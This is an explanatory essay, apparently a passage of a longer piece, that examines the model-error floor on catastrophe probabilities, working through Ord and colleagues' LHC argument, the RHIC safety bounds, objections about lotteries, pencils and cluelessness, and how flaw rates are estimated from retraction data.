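# Criticisms and limits of the model-error floor on catastrophe probabilities

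## What does the model-error argument claim, and how is the floor calculated?

The model-error argument concerns very small probabilities of very large disasters, such as an asteroid impact that kills a billion people or a physics experiment that destroys the Earth. These events are too rare or too new for anyone to find their probability by counting past cases, so experts derive it from scientific reasoning. Any such derivation may contain a mistake. According to the argument, the chance of a mistake puts a lower limit on the probability that a reader should give the disaster, however small the derived figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) gave the argument its standard form in *Probing the Improbable*. They had in mind a dispute over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. It was about to start up, and critics feared that it might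 produce a black hole that would consume the planet.

### The identity and the floor

Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues call it naïve to adopt that number, because it is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The number cannot include the chance that the argument itself is mistaken, because estimating that chance would take a second argument about the first, which could also be mistaken.

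Let X stand for the catastrophe occurring and A for the safety argument being sound. Not-A then means that the argument contains a serious flaw. The axioms of probability give an identity:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not-A) P(not-A)

P(X|A), the probability of X given A, is the reported estimate, here one in a billion. P(not-A) is the flaw rate, and P(A) is one minus the flaw rate. P(X|not-A) is the fallback risk, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the fallback risk may be far below one. The reader wants P(X), but the report gives only one of the numbers needed to calculate it, P(X|A).

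Neither product on the right can be negative. Dropping the first therefore leaves an inequality:

P(X) ≥ P(X|not-A) P(not-A)

The right-hand side is the model-error floor. It applies even when the report concludes that the catastrophe is impossible, because that conclusion shows only that P(X|A) is zero. Sandberg restates this case with rough numbers in a later blog post, *Dampening theoretical noise by arguing backwards*, where he says that an argument for zero risk actually gives about a 99% chance of zero risk and a 1% chance of some risk.

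The paper's worked example sets both the flaw rate and the fallback risk at one in a thousand. The first product is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The sum is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported estimate. With these figures, if the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed rather than sound.

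Critics can dispute the two numbers in the floor but not the identity. Nobody can look these numbers up, so the authors estimate the flaw rate from statistics on retractions and errors, and assume a value for the fallback risk.

With those two numbers held at one in a thousand, the size of the correction depends on where the reported estimate starts.

| Reported estimate | Probability after correction | Effect |
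|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | just under 1 in 100 | down by about 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.009 in 10,000 | up by about 1% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | doubled |
| 1 in a billion | just over 1 in a million | multiplied by about 1,000 |

An ordinary risk estimate therefore doesn't need this treatment. The added probability is also tiny in absolute terms, so it matters only when the stakes are high. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand deaths on average, while the same extra chance of a house fire is negligible.

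The floor is easy to confuse with the flaw rate. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, had come close to the argument eight years earlier in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), which criticised the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American accelerator. He held that anyone bounding a risk below some figure needs at least that level of confidence in every hypothesis behind the bound. This is stricter than the identity requires. A flaw rate of one in a thousand is compatible with a risk of about one in a million, provided the fallback risk is also one in a thousand. Kent's rule follows only for someone who sets the fallback risk at one or declines to estimate it. The legal scholar Eric Johnson also works from the flaw rate alone in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). He borrows rates of one in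 10 and one in 100 from studies of published papers and correctly treats them as a ceiling on the LHC's risk.

Ord and colleagues themselves blur the distinction between the chance that an analysis is flawed and the chance of catastrophe. One RHIC analysis took about 30 steps to reach a bound of two in a billion per year. They point out that a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a flaw rate of about 0.3%, which would "easily overshadow" the estimate. But this holds only if the fallback risk, the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed, is above roughly one in 1.5 million. That threshold is low, but someone still has to show that the fallback risk exceeds it.

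### Where a flaw can lie

An argument is sound, in the paper's sense, if its background theories are adequate (T), its model of the particular case is adequate (M) and its calculations are correct (C). "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose at hand. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes and hopeless for the orbitals of electrons. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is the law of gravity. The model settles which bodies to include and what positions, speeds and masses to give them, and the calculation turns all this into a probability. The chance that the argument is sound is then

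P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C)

The model's adequacy depends on the theory's, so the second factor is conditional. The arithmetic can be right or wrong regardless of the physics. If each factor were 99%, the probability that the whole argument is sound would be about 97%.

Ord and colleagues use Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as an example of a failed theory. Kelvin, a Victorian physicist, inferred the age from the rate at which the Earth loses heat. His answer was between 24 and 400 million years, which he later cut to about 20 million. The true figure is about 4.5 billion. Kelvin's mistake was to treat the Earth as a rigid solid, through which heat can only diffuse. His former assistant John Perry pointed out in 1895 that a churning interior would keep the outer crust warm for billions of years. Ord and colleagues instead give the usual explanation, that Kelvin did not know about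 radioactivity, a source of heat inside the Earth that had not yet been discovered. England, Molnar and Richter, in American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007), show that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation would have left the result virtually unchanged. Perry's correction required no new physics, so by Ord and colleagues' own definitions the error was in the model.

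Kelvin did make an error of theory, but it was about the Sun. He estimated that it had been shining for at most 100 million years, because the only plausible energy source known at the time was gravitational contraction. Nuclear fusion was not discovered until decades later. The misplaced example does the argument little harm, since a flaw counts wherever it occurs, but it suggests that flaws in theory and flaws in a model can be hard to tell apart even a century later.

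The Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 is a clearer case of a failed model. American designers expected their new hydrogen bomb to yield five or six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, but it yielded 15. They understood the relevant nuclear theory, but their model of the explosion neglected the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient of the fuel that supplied most of the energy. Fallout landed on inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's 23 crew died. This case is stronger evidence than most because the designers worked in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high.

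As an example of calculation error, the paper cites the Mars Climate Orbiter (which it misnames the Mars Climate Observer), the spacecraft NASA lost at Mars in 1999. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to a file of thruster data in pound-seconds, which the navigators took to be in newton-seconds. Each small push from the thrusters therefore entered the trajectory calculation at less than a quarter of its true size, and the craft reached Mars about 170 kilometres too low. Path estimates from Doppler data alone had consistently put the craft closer to the planet, but nobody resolved the discrepancy in time.

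### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's official safety assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), gave no probability of disaster. It found "no basis for any conceivable threat", which counts as a reported estimate at or near zero in the identity. Johnson reports that Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the risk of disaster at no more than one in 50 million, though according to Ellis, Rees later said that he had never done an estimate. On black holes, the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Johnson explains in a footnote that this was the chance that one particular white dwarf star would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. A number that small is negligible in the sum next to any believable flaw rate.

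Ord and colleagues therefore base their calculation on the floor. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the expected number of deaths is at least 6.5 billion times P(X). If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from an experiment, the floor must not exceed 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The paper grants the LHC a flaw rate of one in 10,000 for the sake of argument, despite reasons to suspect a higher one. Ord had already argued in a blog post, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, that physicists know their theories to be false in just the region the LHC explores, because relativity and quantum mechanics do not yet fit together there. The RHIC had also run for five years on a safety argument with an unnoticed gap. That argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without allowing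 for the fact that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. At a flaw rate of one in 10,000, the fallback risk would have to be below 0.15% (1.5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 1.5 × 10⁻³). At one in a thousand, it would have to be below 0.015%.

The authors stress that these numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on them. A limit of 100,000 expected deaths would allow a fallback risk of 15%, whereas counting the loss of future generations would make every limit stricter. They could find no plausible combination of values that met the bound without substantial argument to support it. They concluded that the safety report "should not be the final word", and that relying on it alone to go ahead would require further work on the flaw rate, the fallback risk, the acceptable death toll and the value of future lives. They did not conclude that the LHC was dangerous. Critics should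 challenge the claim on which the case rests, that since nobody has much idea of the fallback risk, nobody may set it below 0.15% without giving reasons.

### Independent arguments and shared assumptions

If every argument may be flawed, the floor never reaches zero, and a safety case might seem a hopeless undertaking. Ord and colleagues reply that it need not reach zero. It has to be small in comparison with the stakes, and a second argument can shrink it. With two arguments, A₁ and A₂, the catastrophe escapes both only if both are flawed:

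P(not-A₁ and not-A₂) = P(not-A₁) × P(not-A₂|not-A₁)

If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the fallback risk still at one in a thousand, the floor drops from one in a million to one in a billion.

Now suppose that both arguments rest on the same unnoticed assumption, which has a one-in-10,000 chance of being false. Each argument still has a total flaw rate of one in a thousand, but the chance that both fail is now slightly over one in 10,000, almost all of it from the shared assumption. The floor is therefore about one in 10 million, a hundred times higher than if the arguments were independent. Adding more arguments that rest on the same assumption would barely lower it.

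Agreement between arguments is weaker evidence of their independence than it seems. Kelvin had two estimates, one from the Earth's heat and one from the Sun's energy, that agreed on the same wrong answer. According to an article in American Scientist, this agreement undoubtedly strengthened his confidence. Both estimates assumed that no undiscovered source of energy existed. The Sun estimate failed because of that assumption, while the Earth estimate failed separately because it assumed a rigid interior.

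CERN's safety case on black holes gained several layers only after simpler versions ran into trouble. According to Johnson's chronology, physicists gave assurances in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but two teams showed in 2001 that the LHC might. A 2003 CERN report then relied on Hawking radiation, the quantum process by which a black hole should evaporate, but a prominent theorist questioned it in 2004. Giddings and Mangano presented the layered argument in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), which Ord and colleagues single out as a good example of how to bound a risk.

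The first layer of the LHC safety argument gives several theoretical reasons to expect black holes to evaporate. The second covers the case where they don't. Black holes made by colliding quarks would usually carry an electric charge, and matter slows charged objects. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Sun for billions of years at energies above the LHC's, so any stable charged black holes they made would have stopped inside, yet both bodies have survived. Black holes would therefore be dangerous only if they were stable and also lost their charge. Neutral ones made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth and the Sun, so the survival of both doesn't show that neutral black holes are safe.

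The third layer applies even if that is true. In the theories where the LHC could make black holes, extra dimensions of space strengthen gravity at short distances. If this effect starts only below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the Sun's lifetime. If it starts at any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have produced black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars that destroyed them long ago, but astronomers still see those stars. The two ranges overlap, which leaves some margin for error.

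The first two layers are linked, but the link mostly helps. Ellis and colleagues observe that a black hole would lose its charge by a process that relies on principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation. If black holes don't evaporate, they probably don't discharge either, so they stay charged and the second layer holds. P(not-A₂|not-A₁) may therefore be lower than it would be if the layers were independent. But this reassurance also depends on quantum theory, and it is needed only if physicists have misunderstood something about black holes. Giddings and Mangano concede that discharge can take place outside the horizon, the black hole's point of no return, while Hawking radiation involves the horizon itself. If physicists are wrong about the horizon, black holes could discharge without evaporating. This is why Giddings and Mangano wrote the third layer, which depends mainly on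 gravity and the behaviour of matter at distances where physicists have tested both.

The second layer and the dense-star half of the third both rest on a different premise, that cosmic rays have long been making whatever the LHC would make. Giddings and Mangano guard against error here by making worst-case assumptions about what cosmic rays consist of, and it is hard to see how the premise could be badly wrong. But because both arguments depend on it, they are not fully independent. Sandberg's post, *Dampening theoretical noise by arguing backwards*, recommends broad arguments like this because they cover many conceivable disasters at once, including ones nobody has thought of. A single flaw, however, would weaken the case against all of those disasters, and Sandberg wants such arguments to have backups that reach the bound by a different route.

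## Does the argument prove too much, and must a flaw raise the risk?

Correcting a flaw in a safety argument could lower the estimated risk, because the experts may have overlooked something that makes the catastrophe even less likely. Ord and colleagues accept this objection for risks in general. But they reply that when the reported estimate is extremely low, practically any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the probability. By the same reasoning, doubt lowers an extremely high estimate.

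Rearranging the identity shows when the reply works:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(not-A) × [P(X|not-A) − P(X|A)]

The correction raises the estimate only if the fallback risk exceeds the reported estimate. If the reported estimate is 10⁻⁹ and the flaw rate is 10⁻³, a fallback risk of 10⁻³ gives a total of about 10⁻⁶. A fallback risk of 10⁻¹² gives 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻¹⁵, which is slightly below 10⁻⁹. The fallback risk need not exceed 10⁻⁹ just because nearly all numbers between zero and one do.

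This helps the objection less than it might seem to, because the fallback risk can raise the total far more than it can lower it. A fallback risk of zero would lower the total by only 0.1%, while a high one could raise it by a factor of up to a million. Someone unsure of the fallback risk has to average over the possibilities. A one-in-a-million chance that it is 10⁻³ is enough to bring the average up to the reported 10⁻⁹, however small the fallback risk is otherwise. The average must be higher to change the estimate enough to matter in practice. Doubling the estimate takes an average fallback risk of about one in a million, which requires a one-in-a-thousand chance that the risk is 10⁻³. A critic therefore needs good grounds for thinking that the fallback risk is low, not just that it might be.

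### Returning to the prior

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander proposes a way to set the fallback risk. He separates the confidence internal to an argument, which corresponds to P(X|A), from the external confidence a person should have after accounting for the chance that the argument is wrong, which corresponds to P(X). In his example, a forecasting model gives an incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. The chance that a programmer left a serious bug in the model, or that someone swapped the candidates' numbers, is far greater than one in a billion.

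Alexander argues that a possible bug in the model should raise the estimated chance that the incumbent loses. For someone who knows nothing else about the election, he says, that chance was one half before anyone built the model. The model is the only reason to move away from one half, so if it fails, the estimate returns there. With 99% trust in the model, the chance of defeat is about 0.5%, five million times the reported figure. Alexander rejects the objection that a bug could as easily have made the figure too low as too high. If a madman said an angel had given him the same figure, nobody would accept it for that reason.

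In a lottery with a billion players, by contrast, the calculated chance that one of them, Bob, will win is one in a billion, the same as the prior. The draw may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it rigged for Bob than for anyone else. The fallback risk therefore equals the reported estimate, so the bracket in the formula above is zero and the flaw rate makes no difference. Alexander notes one exception, which is that the organisers might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways. This is probably more likely than one in a billion, so if it counts as winning, it accounts for most of Bob's chance.

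If the fallback risk equals the prior, the floor is the flaw rate times the prior. An argument trusted at 99% has a flaw rate of 1%, so it can cut the prior by at most a factor of 100, however small the number it yields. Alexander makes this point against people who had put the chance of an LHC disaster at around 10⁻²⁵ because cosmic rays have never destroyed the Earth. That simple argument did have a flaw, since it does not cover neutral black holes.

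A flawed argument is often still some evidence, because an argument with a gap may be mostly right. The fallback risk is then below the prior, but the rule assumes that a flawed argument is no evidence. The rule also needs a prior. For an election between two candidates, one half is a natural prior, but nothing comparable exists for the destruction of the Earth. Dividing the possibilities into "destroyed" and "not destroyed" would also give one half, which is absurd. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, illustrates the general difficulty with a book drawn from a shelf. Someone who knows nothing about its colour might give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one in n, because there are n possible colours.

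The prior can also be extremely low, as a reader called Randall pointed out in a comment on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, Bruce Schneier's 2009 blog post about Ord and colleagues' paper. Suppose that Randall publishes a paper arguing that he will not be impaled by a pink unicorn, and that one paper in 10,000 is wrong. It does not follow that his risk of impalement is one in 10,000. Even if the paper is flawed, its conclusion has plenty of other support, since nobody has ever seen a unicorn. Another commenter, corvi42, answered that a flaw leaves the risk unchanged only if every reasonable alternative theory gives the event a similarly tiny probability. Nobody can know that without examining the alternatives, which is much harder for untested physics than for unicorns.

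By contrast, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, holds that the fallback risk may be fairly high, in which case most of the danger may lie in the chance that the assessment is wrong. He thinks this especially likely for new technology, complex social dynamics and poorly understood natural phenomena. Which view is right depends on what evidence remains if a particular argument fails. Alexander quotes a creationist who put the odds against a living cell arising by chance at 10⁴⁴⁷⁸²⁹⁶ to one, and concluded that a creator must have made it. The arithmetic may well be correct, but it assumes that all the parts of a cell had to come together at once. Without that assumption, the calculation gives no reason to think a natural origin unlikely, so the fallback probability is high in this case, whereas it is very low for the unicorn.

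### What happened to the RHIC bounds

The RHIC is a useful test because its safety case had a gap. The 30-step analysis that Ord and colleagues cite had bounded the risk at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) identified the gap and gave a repaired bound of 10⁻¹² per year. The two bounds are for different hazards, so the 2,000-fold difference between them doesn't show that correcting the flaw lowered the estimated risk, and it doesn't support the direction objection.

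The earlier figure comes from *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) and applies only to strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which might convert ordinary nuclei into more of the same. Heavy cosmic-ray nuclei sometimes collide nearly head-on in space, much as gold nuclei do in the RHIC. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would end up in the gas that forms stars and eventually destroy those stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy each millennium, so the chance of making a strangelet is below about 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At 20 billion collisions a year, this gives 2 × 10⁻⁹, without using the Earth's own survival as evidence.

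The accelerator's official safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, does use human survival as evidence. The review also considers vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light. Cosmic rays have collided vastly more often than gold nuclei would in the RHIC, and humans are still here. From this the review derived an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ on the probability of vacuum decay over the accelerator's planned ten years. Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in this inference, which is that only survivors can observe that they are still here.

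Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date as evidence instead of our survival. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region of space was likely to have decayed. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so such events can strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. The safety review suggested that natural collisions would trigger disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, which lowers the bound for accelerators to 10⁻¹² per year. Tegmark and Bostrom also applied this bound to strangelets and black holes, although it comes from vacuum decay, which has the weakest evidence against it.

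The published bound for vacuum decay went up after the repair. Much of the increase comes from the cautious factor of 1,000, so its size doesn't measure how serious the flaw was. But losing a piece of evidence did weaken the bound, as one would expect.

Kent's reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, identified a "fundamental error" in the first version of this repair. A strangelet or an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet. For such hazards, a planet's chance of lasting another billion years is the same whenever it formed, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence of how common they are. In an extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for scenarios such as vacuum decay, which can wipe out a region before it has any planets. Kent also observed that,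 on sufficiently conservative assumptions, the review supports a factor of only 10 instead of 1,000. The bound would then be 10⁻¹⁰, and nobody had given a good argument that the chance of those assumptions being correct was small compared with 10⁻¹².

All these figures are upper limits, and Kent (2003) stresses in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they are compatible with a true risk of zero. A change in a bound reflects a change in how much risk the evidence can exclude. Even specialists misread such limits. Dar and colleagues concluded that the RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but Kent points out that their bound allows a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time (5 × 10⁸ years × 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year = 1).

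The accelerator did not destroy the Earth, so its flawed safety argument had a true conclusion. This is very weak evidence about the fallback risk, because the Earth would have had a 99.9% chance of surviving if that risk had been one in a thousand, and would almost certainly have survived if it had been 10⁻¹².

In their review, Jaffe and colleagues note that the strangelet bound fails if dangerous strangelets decay too quickly to reach a star but slowly enough to do harm on Earth. That assumption removes a piece of evidence for safety without making the RHIC any more likely to produce a strangelet. A disaster would still require that strange matter be stable, that small lumps of it last long enough and carry a negative charge, and that gold collisions create them. The review gives theoretical reasons to doubt each of these. If the astrophysical argument fails, the remaining risk is whatever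 those reasons leave, which is probably very little. Kent cautions that the two kinds of argument are not independent, because the astrophysical bounds also rest on theoretical assumptions. A mistake in the theory could therefore undermine both.

### Lotteries and pencils

The other main objection is that the argument proves too much. Suppose that, because any argument may be flawed, no probability should ever go below one in a million. In a lottery with a billion tickets and a single winner, the tickets' chances of winning would then add up to at least 1,000, but they cannot add up to more than one because only one ticket can win. A large enough lottery rules out any uniform floor in this way. Ord and colleagues accept the point, and cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery if people could not correctly predict probabilities below 10⁻⁶.

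Their own floor avoids the contradiction because it is the flaw rate multiplied by a fallback probability. Even if the lottery does not work as expected, at most one ticket can win, so the tickets' fallback probabilities add up to at most one and their floors add up to at most the flaw rate.

The same arithmetic also rebuts a parody by Rob Adams, another commenter on Schneier's post. In Adams's "pencilet" theory, the ground state of all matter is a pencil, and a pencil dropped fast enough will convert the whole universe into pencil. Adams assumes a one-in-10,000 chance that physicists are wrong to reject this theory and, if they are wrong, a one-in-ten chance that it is true. Multiplying these gives a probability of 10⁻⁵, or 60,000 expected deaths in a population of six billion (Adams puts the deaths in the millions). But Adams could have told the same story about spoons or shoes, and matter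 can have only one ground state. A million such theories at 10⁻⁵ each would have a total probability of ten, when the total can't exceed one. Nearly all of them must therefore have far lower fallback risks than Adams assigns, as lottery tickets do.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their argument might seem to prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that this would end the world. They reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible mechanism for destroying the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the expected losses balance out. They also say that their method could lead to incorrect conclusions only if decision theory were flawed. This is too strong, because even a sound decision rule leads to bad decisions when the fallback risk fed into it is badly chosen.

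Without a mechanism, the fallback risk is low but not zero, and even a tiny risk might matter when billions of lives are at stake. The reply therefore depends on the claim that the two possibilities balance.

### When opposite possibilities cancel

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper on nanotechnology, the philosopher Hansson (2005) sets out conditions for this kind of balancing. Hansson examines what he calls mere possibility arguments, which conclude that nobody should take an action because it *could* lead to disaster. Such an argument can be defeated by finding an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and as important, or by showing that the disaster is just as plausible without the action. Almost any action might set off a chain of events that ends in war, but so might doing nothing, and Hansson would leave such possibilities out of most decisions.

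The risk from dropping a pencil cancels out in the same way, but the risk of the LHC making a black hole does not, because that requires collisions and nobody has described how an idle collider could make one. In a later comment on Schneier's post, Randall suggested an opposite effect that might offset this risk: discoveries at the LHC might lead to an energy source or to interstellar travel that one day saves humanity from extinction. Kent agrees that such a benefit could in principle offset a small risk, but adds that it could justify only taking the risk, not calling it negligible.

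The benefit is also rather unspecific by Hansson's standards. He rejects the claim that nanotechnology deserves support because it might provide cheap desalination, since nobody has outlined how it would, and some other technology might do it instead. Randall's hope is likewise a reason to fund science in general, but it gives little reason to run this collider before anyone has checked the safety case further.

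Greaves makes a similar distinction in answering a general worry about long-run consequences. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But for every story in which helping has this result, there is an exact, equally plausible counterpart in which not helping does. The two cancel in the expected value, though the actual consequences almost certainly will not. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness. Her solution needs some principle of indifference, a rule that gives equal probability to possibilities for which the evidence is the same. The red book example shows that no such rule holds without restriction, but she thinks it is safe to apply one to exact counterparts.

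Complex cluelessness arises when we have real reasons to expect an action to have better long-run effects than the alternative, real reasons to expect worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. For example, giving people bed nets to prevent malaria saves children, but it also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether that is good. The opposing reasons are not symmetric, so we can't assume that they cancel.

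Unlike the collider, the pencil is a case of simple cluelessness. For hard cases, Greaves explores the idea that a reasonable person should hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and Mogensen (2019) develops this idea further in *Maximal cluelessness*. Someone who could not choose between fallback risks of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻³ would then give the catastrophe in the earlier example a range from just under 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁶. Under the decision rule Mogensen examines, a person prefers one action to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. A wide range may therefore leave someone with no preference about whether to run the experiment.

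### Unknown unknowns

The philosopher Robert Crease rejects appeals to unidentified error as grounds for action. In *Unknown unknowns*, Crease (2016) responds to an article that warned of LHC dangers nobody had thought of. He considers it a fallacy to treat a lack of evidence as a positive reason to act as if there were evidence. He distinguishes established probabilities, which rest on sound principles and observed frequencies, from fictive ones, which people derive from principles they merely assume. The probabilities for coin tosses and human mortality are established. A fictive one could come from an invented theory in which writing poetry has a non-zero chance of driving people to mass murder, and Crease thinks it would be folly to ban poets because of it. Carlo Graziani had made a similar complaint about Ord and colleagues in the comments on Schneier's post. He argued that data can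 correct a mistaken estimate of the risk from meteors, since meteors do strike the Earth, but that no data constrain disasters theorists have only imagined.

A defender can answer that the model-error argument concerns a named catastrophe and a particular safety argument, while the poetry theory has no more support than the pencilet. The flaw rate also has some basis in frequencies, because researchers can count how often published work turns out to be wrong. Crease's standard would also exclude much of the case for safety. Nobody has observed a black hole evaporating, so a near-zero risk derived from evaporation is fictive by his definition. Cosmic rays and dense stars provide better evidence, but using it still requires assuming that natural collisions resemble those in the machine. Crease's criticism does apply to the fallback risk, for which no comparable record exists.

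How much this matters depends on what the number is used for. Crease compares the appeal to unknown unknowns to shooting a suspect who shows no sign of ill intent, on the grounds that "you never know". Hansson uses the same phrase to defend caution. In his example, a visitor to an arms factory holds a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he would be wise to listen. He loses nothing by heeding the warning, whereas shooting the suspect does certain and serious harm. Further work on the LHC's safety case would have taken money and perhaps time, so it is much closer to heeding the warning than to shooting the suspect.

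## Can the chance of a hidden flaw be measured, and does doubt about it ever end?

Calculating the floor for a particular safety report requires an estimate of how often such reports are flawed. Nobody has a large collection of past catastrophe assessments sorted into sound and flawed, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from other kinds of work.

Ord and colleagues estimate the rate of hidden flaws mainly from retractions, the formal withdrawals of published papers. In 2007 Cokol and co-workers found about 6.3 retractions for every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. They then used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues use this modelled range to suggest that the flaw rate exceeds one in a thousand. The raw retraction rate is about 16 times lower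 than one in a thousand.

Other figures concern calculation errors. Across several hospital studies, a median of about 5% of drug administrations involved a charting error. Between 15% and 40% of those errors were in the dose, which gives a dose error rate of 1% to 2%. Ord and colleagues think that risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic than hospital staff, though not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. At that rate, a 30-step analysis would have about a 3% chance of a mistake. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results were wrong, largely because of rounding and transcription errors.

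Most errors of this kind do not overturn a paper's conclusion, so they are not serious flaws. The floor is the flaw rate multiplied by the fallback risk, so both must use the same definition of a flaw. Suppose that 11% of safety arguments contain some error, but only one in 100 of those errors breaks the argument. The flaw rate is then 0.11%, and a fallback risk of one in a thousand gives a floor of about one in a million. Multiplying the full 11% by the same fallback risk would give a floor 100 times too high. Johnson bases his one-in-10 rate for the LHC on the 11% figure, which he describes as a share of articles, but it is a share of results.

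### Choosing a reference class

An estimated error rate depends on which past cases are used to represent the new one (its reference class), and there is often no obvious way to choose them. The rates that Ord and colleagues mention differ by a factor of about 14,000, from 6.3 in 100,000 for retracted biomedical papers to about 88% for errors in audited spreadsheets.

A collider safety report might be less likely to contain a serious error than the average paper. Ord and colleagues concede that the hard sciences may be less prone to error, and a report on the possible end of the world presumably gets more checking than most. But its authors also hope for a particular answer. Johnson notes that all five members of the group that assessed the LHC came from CERN's own theory division. John Ellis, who worked on the assessment, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion".

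Even in biomedicine, Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of flawed papers, because journals retract a paper only if its flaw is serious and readers notice it. Some errors go unnoticed for years. Biologists put the number of human chromosomes at 48 instead of 46 for more than 30 years. A bug in a standard Java search routine went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. A flaw in a catastrophe estimate could also stay hidden, because nobody can test the estimate under the conditions that matter.

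Newer figures weaken the link between retraction and honest error. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* compares this with several other studies, which attribute 64% to 76% of retractions to misconduct. Of the 381 retracted papers in *Retractions in Rheumatology*, 75.3% involved misconduct and only 14.9% had data errors without it. *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* attributes 63.0% of retractions to misconduct and 21.5% to honest error. Misconduct includes plagiarism and duplicate publication, and a plagiarised argument can be sound, so the retraction rate is not a strict lower bound on serious flaws. Ord and colleagues also leave fraud out of their analysis, so they need the rate for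 honest error alone.

Retractions have become far more common. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports more than 10,000 in 2023, and an average of about 11 per 10,000 papers from 2000 to 2024. That average falls just inside the range from Cokol's model, but it may not confirm the model, because it includes retractions for reasons other than honest error. If honest error caused only 15% to 22% of retractions in science as a whole, as in the rheumatology and Latin American samples, the rate of retractions for honest error would be about two per 10,000 papers.

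Retraction rates also depend on publishers' policies. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) examined 46,087 retractions and found rates from 3.97 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320.02 at Hindawi. Honest mistakes are unlikely to be 80 times as common at one publisher as at another. The ACM, a computing society that describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", has retracted 354 publications, and all but about six of these relate to a single incident. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (2025) reports that retraction criteria differ between fields and that counts for recent years are probably too low because retraction takes time.

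Earlier safety arguments for colliders are a much closer reference class. Three of them later turned out to have problems: the 1999 assurance about black holes, the RHIC review and CERN's 2003 argument from Hawking radiation. If the flaw rate were one in 10,000, the value that Ord and colleagues grant the LHC, the chance that any of ten such arguments was flawed would be only about one in 1,000. The true rate is probably higher, but we can't tell from these cases how much higher, because they are few and people remember them for having gone wrong.

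Engineering reviews can fail in a similar way. Johnson describes a magnet unit for the LHC that exploded during a test in 2007. Its designers had overlooked what the director of the laboratory that built it called a very simple balance of forces, and nobody caught the mistake in four engineering reviews.

### Invented numbers

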